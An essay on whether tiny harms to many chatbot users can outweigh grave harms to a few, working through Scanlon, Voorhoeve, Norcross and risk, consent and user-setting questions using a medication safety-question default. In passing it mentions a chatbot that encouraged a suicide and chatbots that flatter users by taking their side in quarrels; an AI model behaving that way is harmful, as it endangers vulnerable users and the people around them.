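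Scanlon's reasoning depends on who is entitled to object. According to *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé, 2019), he allows people to reject a moral principle only for reasons that bear directly on individuals. A viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes of soccer, and Jones to an hour of agony, but nobody can object to the viewers' total loss because no single person suffers it.

In the medicine example, the people who would die have a much stronger objection than anyone who finds the question annoying. The company should therefore keep the question, even if the chatbot had a trillion users.

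A strict refusal to add up harms across people is hard to accept in other cases. If only the strongest individual claim matters, a hospital must save one person's life rather than prevent others from being paralyzed, no matter how many others there are.

### Adding only comparable harms

One compromise is to add up only the harms that are serious enough to compare with the gravest one at stake. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve calls his version Aggregate Relevant Claims in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). A person's claim to help is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and the right choice satisfies the greatest total of claims that count. On this view, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can. Voorhoeve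 lists Scanlon among those who have defended a view of this kind.

The difficulty is deciding which claims count. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes asking whether a person could justifiably put their own claim first. For example, someone could justifiably spend their money to avoid becoming paraplegic instead of saving a stranger's life, but not to avoid a headache.

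In a survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve cites, 64 percent agreed with him that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31 percent thought no number of either could, and about 5 percent thought enough headaches could. Most respondents were philosophy students or members of a philosophy mailing list, and people interested in the issue were probably more likely to respond.

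By this test, too, the company should keep the safety question, since nobody may let a stranger die to avoid two minutes of annoyance. The test is less helpful for other effects of chatbots. It isn't obvious whether someone may let a stranger die to avoid losing a sister's friendship forever, so it's also unclear whether any number of lasting rifts could outweigh a death.

Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, objects that Voorhoeve's theory leads to circular choices. Suppose that preventing enough broken legs is better than preventing one death, that preventing enough bad headaches is better than preventing those broken legs, and that preventing the death is better than preventing any number of headaches. If a company can prevent only one of these harms, then whichever it chooses, another choice would have been better.

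### When the small effects are risks of death

Voorhoeve discusses only choices whose outcomes are certain, but a company setting a default usually deals with risks. Suppose the safety question also delays people who need an answer urgently, and some of them give up. Dropping the question would lower each user's yearly risk of death by 1 in 10 million, which would prevent about 100 deaths a year among a billion users, but it would still cause ten deaths.

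Someone who adds up all effects will drop the question, because 100 deaths are worse than ten. Parfit thought it plausible, though mistaken, to deny that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit, but not plausible to deny that a very small chance is a chance. If reactors had enough components that each carried a one-in-a-million daily risk of catastrophe, and engineers ignored every such risk, a catastrophe would soon happen.

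People who refuse to add up annoyances can now agree with him. If nobody can tell in advance who would die, dropping the question removes a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10 million for each user and adds one of only 1 in 100 million. Every user is safer, so nobody has to weigh one person's interests against another's.

The disagreement returns if the company knows who the ten people are. Some defenders of the compromise would reduce each user's claim in proportion to the tiny risk. The claims of a billion users would then be too weak to count, and the company would have to protect the ten. Others would treat each user's claim as a claim against death, because death is what the user risks. If a billion users faced separate risks and the question stayed, far more than ten of them would almost certainly die, which is a strong reason to take the risk seriously.

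Thinking about risk also changes the original example, in which users gained only convenience. If the ten deaths could happen to anyone, each user accepts a 1-in-100-million yearly risk of death to avoid two minutes of annoyance. That is roughly the risk of driving a mile in the United States, which has slightly more than one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. People accept that risk to get a cup of coffee. Even someone who refuses to add up harms across people could approve of a trade that each person would accept for themselves.

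In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) uses risks like these to argue that small harms can be added up across people. He thinks most people would rather have one person die than have five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill about five of them. He thinks most would also rather have five million people run that risk than have them all suffer headaches for a day. Together, these judgments imply that one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

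An opponent can reply that running a tiny risk to avoid a headache may be good for each of the five million, while the one person who dies gets nothing in return. The same reply applies to speed limits, but Norcross had already pointed out that some victims of fast traffic are pedestrians, or people who never go near a car and die from the pollution.

Chatbot risks can be just as uneven. If all ten deaths occurred among one million users who take several medicines, each of those users would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, a thousand times the average. They would have good reason to refuse the trade that suits everyone else. If the company could identify these users, it could keep the question for them and drop it for everyone else.

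### Identified and statistical victims

People often care more about one person they have heard of than about a larger number they can't identify. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the American economist Thomas Schelling described a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. If people hear about her, "the post office will be swamped with nickels and dimes to save her." If they hear instead that Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, causing slightly more preventable deaths, few will give money. The girl is an identified victim, while the hospital patients are statistical victims, whose deaths are just as real although nobody can say in advance who they will be.

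Norcross argues that not knowing who the victims are makes no moral difference. He imagines one law that orders the execution of two named people already chosen at random, and another that orders the execution of two people to be chosen at random the next day. The second law is no better, even though no one yet knows who its victims will be.

There can still be good reason to give priority to people in great danger. *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes an epidemiologist who praised population strategies in a talk, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving just over 80 on the motorway. He thought the authorities should focus on reckless young drivers instead. The essay suggests that his inconsistency reflects a real conflict between helping the people at greatest risk and doing the most good overall.

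Lawsuits also favor identified victims. A family suing over a suicide may have a transcript in which a chatbot encouraged it, but a family that loses someone to a slight increase in risk may have no evidence. Suppose a default raises the number of deaths of some kind from 100 to 110 a year. The chance that it caused any particular death is 10 in 110, or about 9 percent. American civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 110 families could lose even though the default caused ten of the deaths. Sridharan (2025) points out in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* that courts accept some kinds of statistical evidence as proof of causation and reject others, so this obstacle isn't absolute.

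A company that mainly wants to avoid lawsuits and bad press will fix its most dramatic failures first. That can save lives, but it gives the company little reason to look for deaths that nobody can trace.

Telling the public how many people a problem affects may not help them judge its harm. *The Bigger the Problem the Littler* (Eskreis-Winkler, Troncoso Peres and Fishbach, 2024) reports 15 studies with 2,636 participants in total. People judged a problem, such as drunk driving or patients not taking their medicine, to be less harmful when they learned how common it was. When a default does very little harm to each user, people may judge that harm correctly but underestimate the total.

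### Have users agreed to the risk?

Experts disagree about trading grave risks to a few people for benefits to many. In *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 experts about chatbots and similar tools that people use for mental well-being. Among those who discussed this trade-off, most who worked in medicine, health policy or health technology were willing to accept severe risks to a few users if many others benefited. They compared such tools to drugs that regulators approve despite rare, fatal side effects. A psychiatric nurse practitioner cited lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder, and put the chance of a serious and possibly fatal skin reaction at about 1 in 1,000.

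Experts in ethics and design mostly had strong reservations. One mentioned a teenager who died by suicide after using a chatbot, and asked whether judging a tool by its effect on the whole population was really "the best we can do." Cooper and colleagues recruited the experts through their professional networks and referrals, and didn't interview patients or users. The interviews show why experts disagree, but not how common each view is in each profession.

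The comparison with drugs leaves out consent. The nurse practitioner discusses the risk of lamotrigine with patients, who can refuse the drug and stand to benefit if they take it. Nobody asks chatbot users whether they mind a default that makes them slightly less willing to apologize, and the company may not know that its chatbot has this effect. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people the default affects, such as the sister who never gets the apology.

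Speed limits at least come from elected governments, although Norcross doubts that this amounts to consent. He notes that only about 39 percent of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, that speed limits weren't a campaign issue, and that children can't vote. Chatbot users have even less say, because a user in Brazil or Kenya can't vote out a company in California the way voters can replace a government that sets a bad speed limit. OpenAI (2026) lists "democratization" first among the five principles that guide its work, but this doesn't give users a vote on defaults.

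A company can't solve this problem by choosing a neutral default, because there may not be one. When a user describes a quarrel, the chatbot can agree, disagree, ask a question or decline to comment, and any of these could influence what the user does next. Cheng and colleagues noted that people often take even a neutral reply as agreement. What seems neutral also varies by country, since a frank answer that is ordinary in one may be insulting in another.

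Governments could make more of these decisions. They already regulate many grave risks, and a rule about dangerous medical advice would be familiar. But if a government decided how readily a chatbot should agree with people, it would also influence what the chatbot told them about politics, religion and their marriages. Many people would trust a government with that power even less than they trust a company.

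### Letting users choose

Users could choose some defaults for themselves. A person who gives up too easily may want encouragement, while another with a habit of risky investments may want blunt criticism, and each may know this better than a company does. Although some had reservations, most of the experts Cooper and colleagues interviewed thought that adults should be responsible for how they use such tools, as long as the developer gives them honest and complete information.

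Many people will never open the settings, so the company's original choice still matters. The company could ask everyone to choose, but if a billion people each spent one minute on a single question, they would spend about 1,900 years in total. That might be worthwhile for a few important defaults, but not for hundreds.

Information may not change what people do either. One expert told Cooper and colleagues that everyone eats potato chips with the nutrition label in front of them, and expected people who enjoyed ChatGPT to ignore a warning similarly. A setting can even remove protection from the people who need it most, because someone who is becoming convinced that the neighbors are spies may well set the chatbot to agree.

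Some defaults also protect people other than the user. A company can't let someone who wants to poison a relative turn off the chatbot's refusals. A setting that makes a chatbot take the user's side in every quarrel affects the other person, who didn't choose it.

In the medicine example, the company could keep the safety question on by default and let adults turn it off. This would remove much of the annoyance, and the people who ran the extra risk would have chosen it. But a warning based on the average user would give the risk as about 1 in 100 million a year, when it might be 1 in 100,000 for someone who takes several medicines. The company should therefore ask about other medicines before it lets anyone turn the question off.
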